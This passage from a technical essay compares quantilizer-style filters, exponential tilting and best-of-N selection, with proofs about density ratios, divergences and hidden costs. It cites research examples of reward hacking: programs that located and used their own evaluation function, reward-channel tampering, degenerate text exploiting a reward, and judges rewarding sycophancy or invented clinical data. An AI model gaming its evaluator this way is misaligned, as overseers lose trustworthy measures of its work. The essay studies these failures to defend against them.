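| Fraction kept | Average score | Good behaviour, filter | Good behaviour, tilt |
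|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.98 | 62% | 52% |
| 16% | 2.79 | 50% | 43% |
| 4.5% | 3.75 | 25% | 32% |

The mild filter does better than the tilt because moderately high-scoring behaviour is mostly good, and the tilt already gives too much weight to the extremes. The strict filter does worse because it keeps only the extremes, while the tilt retains some moderate behaviour. If we could tune each rule perfectly, the filter would do better, with a best share of 63% at q ≈ 0.57, while no temperature gets the tilt above 54%.

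Gui and colleagues prove that very strong selection can even do worse than random choice if the errors are normal but their variance is largest at low true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption, and constructs a case in which a lighter-tailed error makes the true goal collapse faster. So light-tailed errors don't guarantee that high scores are trustworthy.

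### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The chat model's texts are the more relevant test, because a sensible base distribution doesn't consist of random tokens.

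Sampling can't reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The sequences they found were so improbable under the chat model that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from that model, and it would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they don't rule out others that are easier to exploit.

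Other evidence suggests light tails, at least for reward models on ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), a normal curve fits the top 20% of a reward model's scores in nine additional test cases, although the rest of each distribution is far from normal. But these fits can't show what happens above the highest observed score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric tail model or check whether their estimates were stable.

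(The terms vary here too. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), rewards have an upper limit and a "heavy tail" means that many responses score close to it, which is a different property from the one Kwa and colleagues study.)

Scores tied to real-world outcomes may be different. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about its authors' results, notes that financial returns and wealth are heavy-tailed, and that agents which exploit faults in physics simulators often get rewards thousands of times larger than normal.

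To observe the failure, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model after adding to its reward an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often it wrote the word "the". Training adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The model wrote reasonable text at first but ended up repeating "the", earning rewards above a billion. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

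Zhang and colleagues tested whether a higher-order Rényi penalty helps. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They trained a language model with either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

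This supports limiting large density ratios, but some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty at higher orders. Every run multiplied the divergence by the same constant, and a given policy has a larger Rényi divergence at a higher order. In a second experiment, a language model searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The same pattern appeared without any artificial change to the scores.

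Gui and colleagues looked for failures among existing answers to mathematics, science, coding and other questions. Across 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, failures at the highest scores were rare, and all of them were in code generation. But each question had only 32 answers, too few to show much about the top 1%.

### Capping the density ratio

The post by Kwa and colleagues suggests two remedies. One is to cap how much more likely any action can become, "similar to quantilizers". In the Pareto example above, the distribution with an average score of 33 had a KL divergence close to zero but made scores above a million 10,000 times as likely as under B. Capping the ratio at 10 excludes that distribution. The highest average score under that cap is 13.9, which the hard filter with q = 0.1 achieves.

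According to the post, the cap "still results in positive utility" when errors are heavy-tailed. For the hard filter with independent errors, this is right in the sense that average quality can't fall below its value under B, though the gain may be tiny if q is very small, as with the 52% of careful drives. With dependent errors, the claim can be false. In the table of good and bad behaviour, keeping the top 4.5% caps the ratio at 22 and cuts the share of good behaviour from 50% to 25%. Whatever the errors, the cap still limits how much hidden costs can grow.

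The other remedy is to bound the reward, for example by clipping it. A tilt then exists at every temperature. If we clip the 1,000 Pareto scores at 10, about 32 demonstrations typically reach the limit and get equal weights, so the outlier no longer dominates. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

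### Discarding the very top

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one could drop them too and keep, say, the 90th to 99th percentiles. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) gives a practical example in which a language model wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. The best genuine solutions scored about 0.01, but some programs searched the running software for the function that evaluated them and used it to pick their answers. These programs typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers removed every solution above that score.

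*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) starts from a similar premise, that an agent which tampers with its own reward signal may get far more reward than it would in normal states. It proposes choosing at random among all states with an observed reward above some level δ, including the highest-scoring ones. If true rewards are never negative and a fraction f of these states is corrupt, the average true reward is at least δ · (1 − f). The method therefore works well when only a small fraction of the states above δ are corrupt.

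Discarding the highest-scoring demonstrations helps when average quality falls at the highest scores. For the careful and careless drives with Pareto errors, keeping scores from 6 to 10 retains 47% of the drives, of which 96% are careful. If the top 47% are kept instead, 93% are careful. With independent normal errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so discarding the top scores only removes good behaviour. The loss is modest for a filter. Keeping the top 10% of normal scores except the top 1% lowers the average score from 1.755 to 1.654, and the gain in quality shrinks by the same 6%. The loss is larger for the tilt with λ = 1.755, which gives that top 1% a probability of 28%. Dropping it lowers the average score from 1.755 to 1.28.

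Discarding the top scores therefore makes sense only if the harm is known to be there. If the harm could be anywhere in the ranking, keeping the 90th to 99th percentiles is worse than keeping the whole top tenth, because the average score is lower and any harm in that band becomes more common as the density ratio rises from 10 to 11.1. Discarding the top also requires knowing where genuine performance ends. On the scheduling task, a cut-off of 0.015 would miss a cheating program that scored 0.009 and remove a real breakthrough that scored 0.016.

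It may be better to look at the top demonstrations before deciding. A reader of the post by Kwa and colleagues argued that rewards extreme enough to influence training should be easy to catch as outliers. Kwa and colleagues accepted the criticism and revised their claim to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than impossible, though they still worried about future training methods whose outliers people can't observe. The reader's point is strong for imitation from a fixed dataset, because any outlier is already in the data. Looking at the ten highest-scoring demonstrations out of a thousand takes little time, and it works if a person can recognize the bad ones on sight.

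## What each rule guarantees about hidden costs

People often can't spot the bad demonstrations by inspection because they don't know which harms the score misses. The best they can do then is limit how much any of these harms can grow. The hard filter limits the growth of every hidden cost at once. Exponential weighting limits a hidden cost's growth only if the scores have an upper bound or we know something about that cost.

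### Harm in the top fraction

Suppose ten drives contain three red-light violations in total. Any two drives we keep contain at most three violations, so the average per drive can rise from 0.3 to at most 1.5, a factor of five.

The general proof is just as short. The hard filter H has Hᵢ ≤ Bᵢ/q for every behaviour i, and a hidden cost is never negative, so

expected cost under H = Σ Hᵢ · cᵢ ≤ Σ (Bᵢ/q) · cᵢ = (expected cost under B)/q

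According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, sampling from the top 10% of actions causes on average at most 10 times as much harm as sampling from the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. This holds for any non-negative harm with a finite average in the demonstrations, even if we don't know what the harm is or how it relates to the score.

The limit is exact when all the harm is in behaviours above the threshold. It is relative to the demonstrators' own harm, so it gives little protection if they are careless. If they run a red light on 30% of drives, a clone of the top tenth may run one on every drive.

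### Why the density ratio needs a cap

Taylor also proved the converse. If no hidden cost, whatever it is, can average more than 1/q times as much under a distribution P as in the demonstrations, then P must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. If some behaviour i had Pᵢ > Bᵢ/q, a hidden cost of 1 that occurs only in behaviour i would have an expected value of Bᵢ in the demonstrations and Pᵢ under P, which exceeds the allowed factor of 1/q.

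Limiting every non-negative cost to 1/q times its old average is therefore equivalent to capping the density ratio at 1/q. By the exchange argument, the hard filter has the highest expected score under that cap. This is the sense in which MIRI calls quantilization optimal.

The proof depends heavily on the word "every", which allows for a harm confined to a single behaviour, possibly the one P favours most. If we know the harm is more spread out, a weaker condition can be enough, and then the filter may not be the best rule.

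### Choosing q

The guarantee can help to choose q if we can estimate k, the average hidden cost in the demonstrations, in the same units as the score. The average score minus the average hidden cost is then at least

average kept score − k/q

Suppose one of the ten drivers ran a red light, and we consider this as bad as losing 5 minutes. Then k = 0.5. Imitating all ten drives guarantees 5.5 − 0.5 = 5, and keeping only the fastest also guarantees 5. Keeping the top two guarantees 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, and keeping the top four guarantees 7.25. Keeping the top three gives the best guarantee, 7.33.

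If the scores vary continuously, the best threshold m satisfies

average under B of max(s − m, 0) = k

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives q = √(2k). If the hidden cost averages k = 0.005 in the demonstrations, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If k is 0.5 or more, keeping everything is best.

No distribution has a better guarantee than the filter with the best q, as Carey shows by restating Taylor's proof. If a distribution P has a largest density ratio of R, all the harm might be in the behaviour with that ratio, so P guarantees only its average score minus k · R. The filter with q = 1/R loses the same amount and has at least as high an average score. For the ten drives with k = 0.5, exponential weighting guarantees at most 6.55, at a temperature of about 1.8, compared with 7.33 for the filter.

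### The largest exponential weight

The tilt's density ratio is largest at the highest score, s_max, so

expected cost under the tilt ≤ (exp(s_max/τ)/Z) · (expected cost under B)

For the ten drives, the factor is 2.10 at τ = 5 and 6.32 at τ = 1. Both guarantees are as reliable as the filter's, but a filter with the same cap has a higher average score.

If the scores have no upper limit, the factor has none either. On a finite dataset, it tends to rise with the number of demonstrations. With standard normal scores and λ = 1.755, the largest ratio is typically about 50 among a thousand demonstrations and about 900 among a million.

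When the weights apply to whole demonstrations, the factor is easy to check before training because it is the largest weight divided by the mean weight. If it is too high, raising the temperature lowers it. This check usually doesn't work for weights on single actions, because most states have too few recorded actions.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

The tilt solves a problem about KL divergence, so perhaps we should judge it by a guarantee based on KL divergence. One follows from the inequality that fixed the temperature earlier, which holds for any quantity in place of the score. With the hidden cost as that quantity and 1/t in place of τ, it becomes

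expected cost under P ≤ (1/t) · [KL(P‖B) + ln(average under B of exp(t · c))]

for every t > 0. To use this, we need the average of exp(t · c) to be finite for some t, which is a much stronger requirement than a finite average cost. Heavy-tailed costs fail it. Crashes might be an example, if most are scrapes and a few are motorway pile-ups. The construction by Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed scores works just as well for heavy-tailed costs, so some distributions have almost no KL divergence from the demonstrations and as high an expected cost as one likes.

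The chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee under a milder condition. It is the average under B of (P/B − 1)², or equivalently the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. The change in expected cost is the average under B of

(P/B − 1) · (c − average cost under B)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the averages of the squares. Therefore

expected cost under P ≤ expected cost under B + √(chi-squared · variance of c under B)

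Here the cost needs only a finite variance. The chi-squared divergence of the tilt can be finite even if its density ratio is unbounded, as with normally distributed scores. When the divergence is finite, exponential weighting has a guarantee against costs of known variance.

If one of the ten drivers ran a red light, the average is 0.1 violations per drive and the variance is 0.09. The chi-squared limit on violations per drive is 0.27 at τ = 5 and 0.67 at τ = 1, not far above the true worst cases of 0.21 and 0.63. For the top two drives, the chi-squared limit is 0.70, while the cap gives the exact worst case of 0.50.

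### Rare events

For rare events the three kinds of limit give very different results. Suppose that instead of using the filter with q = 0.1 we allow any distribution with a divergence no larger than the filter's, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and ask how likely a harmful event could become. The answer depends on which divergence we limit:

| Probability under B | KL divergence up to ln 10 | Order-2 divergence up to ln 10 | Density ratio up to 10 |
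|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.009% | 0.000001% |

The figure of 20% is easy to check. Raising a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 0.203 multiplies it by 203,000, and everything else shrinks to 0.797 of its former probability. The KL divergence is

0.203 · ln 203,000 + 0.797 · ln 0.797 = 2.48 − 0.18 = 2.30

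Under a ratio cap of 10, the same event can rise only to 1 in 100,000.

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a KL limit protects only slightly better against an event that is a thousand times rarer. If an event has probability p in the demonstrations, the limit lets its probability rise to roughly the KL limit divided by the logarithm of 1/p. A KL limit therefore doesn't rule out behavior that the demonstrators almost never showed.

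However, these are the worst distributions within each limit, and exponential weighting seldom produces them. With normally distributed scores, exponential weighting with a KL divergence of ln 10 raises the probability of the top-scoring millionth of behaviour to about 0.5%, not 20%. It would reach 20% only if the harmful event scored far above everything else and everything else scored about the same.

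### Conditional and entropic value-at-risk

The worst cases above have names in finance. If the density ratio can't exceed 1/q, the highest possible expected cost is the conditional value-at-risk, with costs in place of investment losses. If the KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/q), the highest possible expected cost is the entropic value-at-risk:

minimum over t > 0 of (1/t) · [ln(average under B of exp(t · c)) + ln(1/q)]

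This is the KL guarantee with the best choice of t. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) note in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* that the distribution with this cost is an exponential tilt of B. That tilt uses the cost, whereas exponential weighting uses the score, so the worst case for exponential weighting is a score that rises in step with the hidden cost.

Both quantities are coherent risk measures, according to *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022), so the worst case for two harms together is never more than the sum of their separate worst cases. We can therefore find limits for speeding and for running red lights separately, then add them to get a limit for both together.

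Pichler and Schlotter give a formula that covers the Rényi orders in between. For a limit ε on the divergence of order α, and with p = α/(α − 1), the highest expected cost is

minimum over x of [ x + exp(ε/p) · (average under B of max(c − x, 0)^p)^(1/p) ]

At infinite order p is 1, and this is the conditional value-at-risk. As the order falls towards 1, p grows without limit and ever higher powers of the cost matter. For a limit of ln 10, two examples show the effect:

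| Hidden cost under B | Average under B | Worst case, density ratio up to 10 | Worst case, order 2 | Worst case, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail, scale 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 4.89 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 3 | 13.9 | no limit | no limit |

For light-tailed costs the difference between the ratio cap and the KL limit is modest. For heavy-tailed ones, only the cap gives any guarantee.

### Rare bad outputs that score well

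Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple setting in which a score can go wrong in this way. A language model's outputs are either good or bad, and bad ones are rare. A second language model, the judge, gives every good output a score of 0 and every bad one a score of γ > 0, although a bad output's true value is −1.

On typical outputs the judge looks accurate. If 0.1% of outputs are bad and γ = 1, its mean squared error is only 0.001 · (1 + 1)² = 0.004. But exponential weighting multiplies the odds of a bad output by

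exp(γ/τ) = exp(λγ)

and nobody knows γ, since anyone who knew it could correct the judge. The table compares a tilt at λ = 4 with a filter that keeps the top tenth. The last column gives the q at which a filter would match the tilt, because with only two scores every tilt is equivalent to some filter.

| Margin γ | Bad outputs under the tilt | Bad outputs under the filter, q = 0.1 | Matching q for the tilt |
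|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 1% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 1% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 1% | 0.019 |
| 2 | 75% | 1% | 0.0013 |

Either rule could have produced any of these results, but you can tell the cap in advance from q and not from τ. Setting q = 0.1 guarantees that no bad output becomes more than ten times as common, whereas the cap for λ = 4 could be anywhere between 1.5 and 750 times.

The tradeoff is that the filter treats a slight preference for bad outputs like a strong one. At these settings, exponential weighting does less harm than the filter whenever γ is below about 0.58. If the judge makes many small mistakes, exponential weighting may well be the safer choice.

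Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried exponential weighting on a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. They restricted the model to the correct answer and the user's answer so they could compute the weighted probabilities exactly. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before weighting and 37.7% of the time at λ = 4. A filter that kept the top half of the probability for each question could at most have doubled the error rate, to 6.2%.

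Their remedy is to measure the hidden cost with a few carefully chosen expert labels. Labelling typical outputs is inefficient because nearly all of them are good. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, 100 random labels have a 90% chance of missing every bad one. So they choose outputs to label in proportion to the highest probability the tilt could give each one under any plausible correction of the judge. On the trivia questions, 256 labels chosen this way reduced the error rate after tilting to 2.1%, compared with more than 33% when the 256 labels were on typical answers.

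They found a similar difference when training a model to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs, and another model revised its instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight were typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the eight came from the new method, the share fell to 1.0%. (The labels came from a stronger language model, not from physicians.)

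### Clipping restores a cap

With exponential weighting, clipping the scores caps the tilt's density ratio regardless of the data. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that if every score is between −M and M, the ratio is between exp(−2M/τ) and exp(2M/τ). Larchenko's garment-folding system clips scores to ±2 at τ = 1, which limits the ratio to e⁴, or about 55.

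The ratio gets close to 55 only if nearly all the scores are at −2 and a few are at +2. Usually it is much lower. The exponential function is convex, so Z is at least the exponential of the mean score divided by τ, and it follows that

largest density ratio ≤ exp((s_max − mean score)/τ)

If the clipped scores average zero, as we would roughly expect of advantages, the cap is e² ≈ 7.4, which is slightly stricter than the filter's guarantee at q = 0.13.

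Clipping the weights also caps the ratio, at the maximum weight divided by the mean of the clipped weights. With a maximum weight of 20, the cap is 20 if that mean is 1 and 200 if it is 0.1. To guarantee a cap of 10, one can lower the maximum weight until it is ten times the mean of the clipped weights.

Among all distributions with a density ratio of at most 10, the resulting distribution has the highest expected score minus τ times the KL divergence. An exchange argument shows this, because the optimal distribution must weight behaviours below the cap exponentially relative to one another and hold the others at the cap. The result becomes the hard filter as τ approaches zero and the ordinary tilt as the cap grows.

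On the ten drives, with τ = 1 and a cap of 5, the fastest drive has 50% of the probability, the next has 32% and the third has 12%. The average score is 9.21 and the KL divergence is 1.09. Keeping only the top two drives, which has the same cap, gives an average score of 9.5 and a KL divergence of 1.61. The capped exponential weighting therefore averages 0.29 minutes less, but it keeps every drive and stays closer to the demonstrations by KL divergence, with the same guarantee about hidden costs.

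However, Larchenko clips the advantages of single frames, and ratios multiply over a task. A cap of 7.4 on each of ten successive choices therefore allows a factor of nearly 500 million for the whole sequence. MIRI likewise lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly.

How much this matters depends on whether the harm adds up step by step. Suppose a car passes the same junctions whatever it does, and each red light it runs is a separate harm. Capping the ratio at 7.4 at each junction then limits the average total harm to 7.4 times its old value. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of choices, each harmless on its own, only the limit for the whole sequence applies.

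### Unmeasured benefits

So far the score has left out only harm, but it could also leave out something good. Suppose that nine of the ten drivers stop for pedestrians, which is worth 1 minute each on our scale, while the fastest driver doesn't and causes harm worth 9 minutes. The unmeasured part of their driving averages zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. Keeping only the two fastest drives gives an average of (1 − 9)/2 = −4 minutes.

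Carey works out what happens to the filter's guarantee in such cases. Suppose the demonstrators' average implicit reward (everything that matters apart from the score) is at least −k. If the implicit reward is never above c, then the average total performance of the filter is at least

average kept score − k/q − (1/q − 1) · c

This follows from treating c minus the implicit reward as a hidden cost. The hidden cost is never negative and averages at most c + k in the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q after filtering. For the drivers, k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.2, so the hidden cost averages at most 5 and the implicit reward averages at least −4, which matches the loss of 4 in the example. Carey proves that the filter still has the best guarantee in this case, though the guarantee can be poor when q is small.

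If the implicit reward has no upper limit but is never below −c, the filter can drop behaviours of enormous hidden value, and everything it keeps may be as bad as possible. It therefore guarantees only the average kept score minus c. Always choosing the highest-scoring behaviour guarantees more, the maximum score minus c. Imitating everything guarantees the demonstrators' average score minus k. Carey proves that one of these two extremes always has a guarantee at least as good as that of any rule in between, including the filter and exponential weighting, so there is no worst-case reason to compromise under these assumptions.

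When the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule makes some behaviour more common and another less common. If the first has a harm and the second has a benefit that cancels it in the demonstrations, the rule produces a net loss. For example, if the fastest of the ten drives has a harm of 10 and the slowest has a benefit of 10, keeping the top two loses 5 on average and exponential weighting at τ = 5 loses 1.75. These losses grow in proportion to the harm and benefit, so they have no upper limit.

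Exponential weighting seems to lose less when the demonstrations contain both unmeasured harms and unmeasured benefits. At τ = 5 it keeps at least 35% of any benefit and multiplies any harm by at most 2.10. The top-two rule may lose all of the benefit and multiply the harm by 5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because τ = 5 is a much milder setting. At τ = 1, exponential weighting loses 6.3 in the same example.

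The chi-squared guarantee also covers this case, because its proof doesn't depend on the sign of the cost. If the implicit reward has finite variance, its average falls by at most √(chi-squared · variance). Anyone who can bound that variance has a guarantee even where Carey's theorem rules one out, because the theorem allows implicit rewards of any size.

The task determines which assumption is realistic. When the task is driving to an address, a score can measure most of what makes one trip better than another, and the effects it misses are mostly harmful. A system that runs a company or advises a government can do great unmeasured good as well as great harm. MIRI describes a version of this problem as a limitation of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

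### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

Every guarantee so far is a comparison with B, so none covers behaviour that has zero probability under B. The ideal distributions don't need such a guarantee, because they also give that behaviour zero probability, but a trained network might give it some probability. By Carey's version of Taylor's theorem, if a system gives any probability to an action absent from the demonstrations, its performance has no lower limit, because the loss from that action can be arbitrarily large.

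This is a serious problem when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Each exact angle has zero probability under B, so a system that always outputs one chosen angle has an infinite density ratio. Carey notes that this applies to any method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. It also applies to a clone that samples actions in training but outputs only its average action in use. To keep the guarantee, the system must continue to sample its actions.

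Ganguly and Křetínský propose measuring divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move rather than how much the ratios change. They computed the worst-case loss in a small example where a disaster had zero probability, then raised the disaster's loss from 50 to 1,000. The entropic value-at-risk didn't change, while their own measure rose by 807.5.

The same idea gives a partial guarantee for clones. If a clone's behaviour is within an average distance d of the target distribution, and the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, then imperfect copying adds at most d · L to the expected cost. This bound is useful for costs like fuel consumption, which changes gradually with how hard the driver accelerates. It doesn't help with a cliff edge or an oncoming lorry, where a difference of a few centimetres can cause a crash.

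### When exponential weighting does less harm

The rule with the better guarantee doesn't always cause less harm. If the hidden cost is unrelated to the score, both rules leave its average unchanged. A small decrease in the temperature of an exponential weighting raises the expected cost only if cost and score are positively correlated under that weighting.

If the cost does depend on the score, the outcome depends on where in the ranking the harm is. Take scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the filter with q = 0.1, and the tilt with the same average score of 0.95, which has τ ≈ 0.05. Suppose that every behaviour in one band of the ranking is harmful and the rest are harmless:

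| Harmful band | Harm under B | Harm under the filter | Harm under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| 90th to 92nd percentile | 2% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 99th to 100th percentile | 1% | 10% | 18% |

The filter does three times as much harm as the tilt when the harmful behaviours score just above the threshold, because it gives them the same weight as the very best. For example, good but not excellent drivers might get into the top tenth by rolling through stop signs, while the fastest drivers get there by knowing the city.

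In that situation exponential weighting is the better choice, but no one can tell from the scores alone whether that situation holds. Anyone who knows which drives contain the harm can do better than either rule by removing them from the data.

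## Best-of-N and exponential tilting in language models

A language model can produce its own demonstrations. In best-of-N, we ask it the same question N times, score the responses, and keep the one with the highest score. The base distribution B is the model's distribution of responses to that question. The selected response can be shown to the user or used as training data. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) mention in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned their model on best-of-N outputs.

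### A filter with a random threshold

Suppose the scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen, and let F(s) be the fraction of base samples that score below s. A draw with score s wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F(s)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so

P/B = N · F(s)^(N−1)

The ratio is N at the top of the ranking and falls smoothly to zero at the bottom. As with the hard filter, the ratio depends only on the ranking and its maximum is known in advance, so no hidden harm can grow by more than a factor of N.

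Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the part of the base distribution B that scores higher. Best-of-N is therefore a hard filter whose threshold, the runner-up's score, changes from round to round. With N = 10, the filter keeps 2/11 of B on average, or about 18%.

The same formula is also an exponential tilt:

N · F(s)^(N−1) = N · exp((N − 1) · ln F(s))

Here the logarithm of the rank, ln F(s), replaces the score, and the temperature is 1/(N − 1). The logarithm varies widely among bad responses but hardly at all among good ones. It rises by 0.69 from the 10th percentile to the 20th, but by only 0.009 from the 99th to the 99.9th. This is why the ratio levels off among the highest-ranked responses.

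Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-N equals the tilt of the original score only if the scores have an upper limit b and F(s) = exp((s − b)/θ) below it, for some θ. This means the shortfalls from the best possible score must follow an exponential distribution with mean θ. The matching temperature is θ/(N − 1), so if drives have such shortfalls, averaging 5 minutes, best-of-6 is the tilt at τ = 1 minute.

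They also show that the KL divergence between the two rules, divided by the number of tokens (words or parts of words), goes to zero as outputs get longer. The result assumes, as an idealization, that each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier tokens, the score is a sum of local scores, and N grows exponentially with length. The total divergence may still grow, and the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical. With a KL budget of 0.1 per token, 100 tokens need about 22,000 samples and 200 tokens need nearly half a billion.

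### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Write u for F(s). Under B, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-N it has density N · u^(N−1), which gives ln u an average of −1/N. The KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1) · ln u, so

KL(P‖B) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 10 this is 1.40.

If scores can tie, or the same response can come up twice, the formula only gives an upper bound on the divergence. We can show this by attaching a random number to each draw and using it to break ties. The pairs of response and number have a continuous ranking, so the formula is exact for them. Dropping the numbers afterwards can reduce the divergence but can't increase it.

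The formula can greatly overstate how far selection moves the distribution. Drawing ten times from the ten drives, with repeats allowed, and keeping the fastest gives a KL divergence of 1.36, while the formula gives 1.40. With 100 draws, the formula gives 3.62, but the true value can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30, because there are only ten drives. With pass/fail scores and a success rate of 60%, the divergence can't exceed 0.51, however large N is.

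### What ten draws achieve

The table extends the earlier comparison for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every rule in it has a largest density ratio of 10. (Best-of-Poisson is a variant of best-of-N with a random number of draws.)

| Rule | Average score | KL(P‖B) | Order 2 | KL(B‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 2.303 | infinite |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.403 | 1.661 | 6.70 |
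| Best-of-Poisson, 10 draws on average | 0.901 | 1.315 | 1.615 | 2.94 |
| Tilt | 0.900 | 1.303 | 1.609 | 2.70 |

Best-of-N lies between the other two, but much closer to the tilt. If we match average scores instead, best-of-19 and the tilt both reach 0.950, with KL divergences of 1.997 and 1.996 respectively. This gap in KL divergence is largest at N = 3, where it is about 0.023.

With standard normal scores, best-of-16 has an average score of 1.766 and a KL divergence of 1.84. That divergence is near the middle of the range between exponential tilting and keeping the top fraction, which have divergences of 1.56 and 2.30 at about the same average.

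All the rules in the table can take the same number of draws on average. For the filter, we draw responses until one clears the threshold, which takes 1/q = 10 draws on average. This requires knowing the 90th-percentile score for that question. For the tilt, we accept each draw with probability exp((s − s_max)/τ) and try again if we reject it. The average number of draws equals the largest density ratio, which is again 10.

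In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call exact tilting impossible in practice because choosing each token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation. This is an obstacle to generating a tilted response token by token, but not to sampling whole responses if the scores have a known upper limit and the largest ratio is moderate.

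### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates from B and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(s/τ). It approaches best-of-N as τ goes to zero and an ordinary draw from B as τ grows. With τ fixed, it approaches the exponential tilt as N grows. Phan and colleagues proved that its KL divergence from B is never greater than the tilt's.

Soft best-of-N is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and then picking the response with the highest total, as in ordinary best-of-N. The noise must have scale τ and come from a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed towards high values.

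For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL(P‖B) ≤ ln [ N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R/τ)) ]

The proof bounds the log density ratio of each response, so the expression in brackets also caps the largest ratio. For N = 10, R = 1 and τ = 0.5, the cap is 4.5. Best-of-10 allows a ratio of up to 10, and the range of the scores alone limits the tilt's ratio to e² ≈ 7.4. Drawing few candidates and choosing softly among them therefore gives a tighter bound than either limit alone.

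How many candidates does it take to imitate the tilt? A result that Aminian and colleagues take from earlier work leads to

KL(tilt‖soft best-of-N) ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared/N)

where chi-squared is the divergence of the tilt from B. For the tilt of standard normal scores with an average of 1.755, it is about 21, so 100 candidates bring the divergence below 0.19. If the chi-squared divergence is infinite, as it can be with heavy-tailed scores, the bound is no help for any N.

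### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result as N. For evenly distributed scores, the density ratio is

P/B = (1 + μs) · exp(−μ(1 − s))

This looks like a tilt multiplied by a slowly varying factor. The largest ratio is 1 + μ, which is also the average number of draws.

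They report that best-of-N's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the exponential tilt with the same average score. They calculated this bound numerically, assuming scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bound is loose, since their formulas give a largest gap of about 0.0007, near μ = 3.5.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniformly distributed scores loses little generality, because one can replace any score with its percentile. Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks, so this replacement doesn't affect it. But the replacement does change the exponential tilt, which then weights outputs by percentile instead of by the original score. With normally distributed scores, tilting by the original score can raise an output's probability by an unlimited factor, while Best-of-Poisson still raises it by at most a factor of 1 + μ. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a close substitute for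 the percentile tilt, which isn't usually the tilt that training with a KL penalty produces.

### Regret under a faulty reward model

So far we have taken the scores at face value. Aminian and colleagues ask what happens when a reward model's scores differ from the true rewards. They measure regret, which is how far the average true reward falls short of that of the best possible response. For soft best-of-N, with true and estimated rewards between 0 and R, they prove that

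regret ≤ e(τ) · (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R · √(½ · ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + τ · ln C₂

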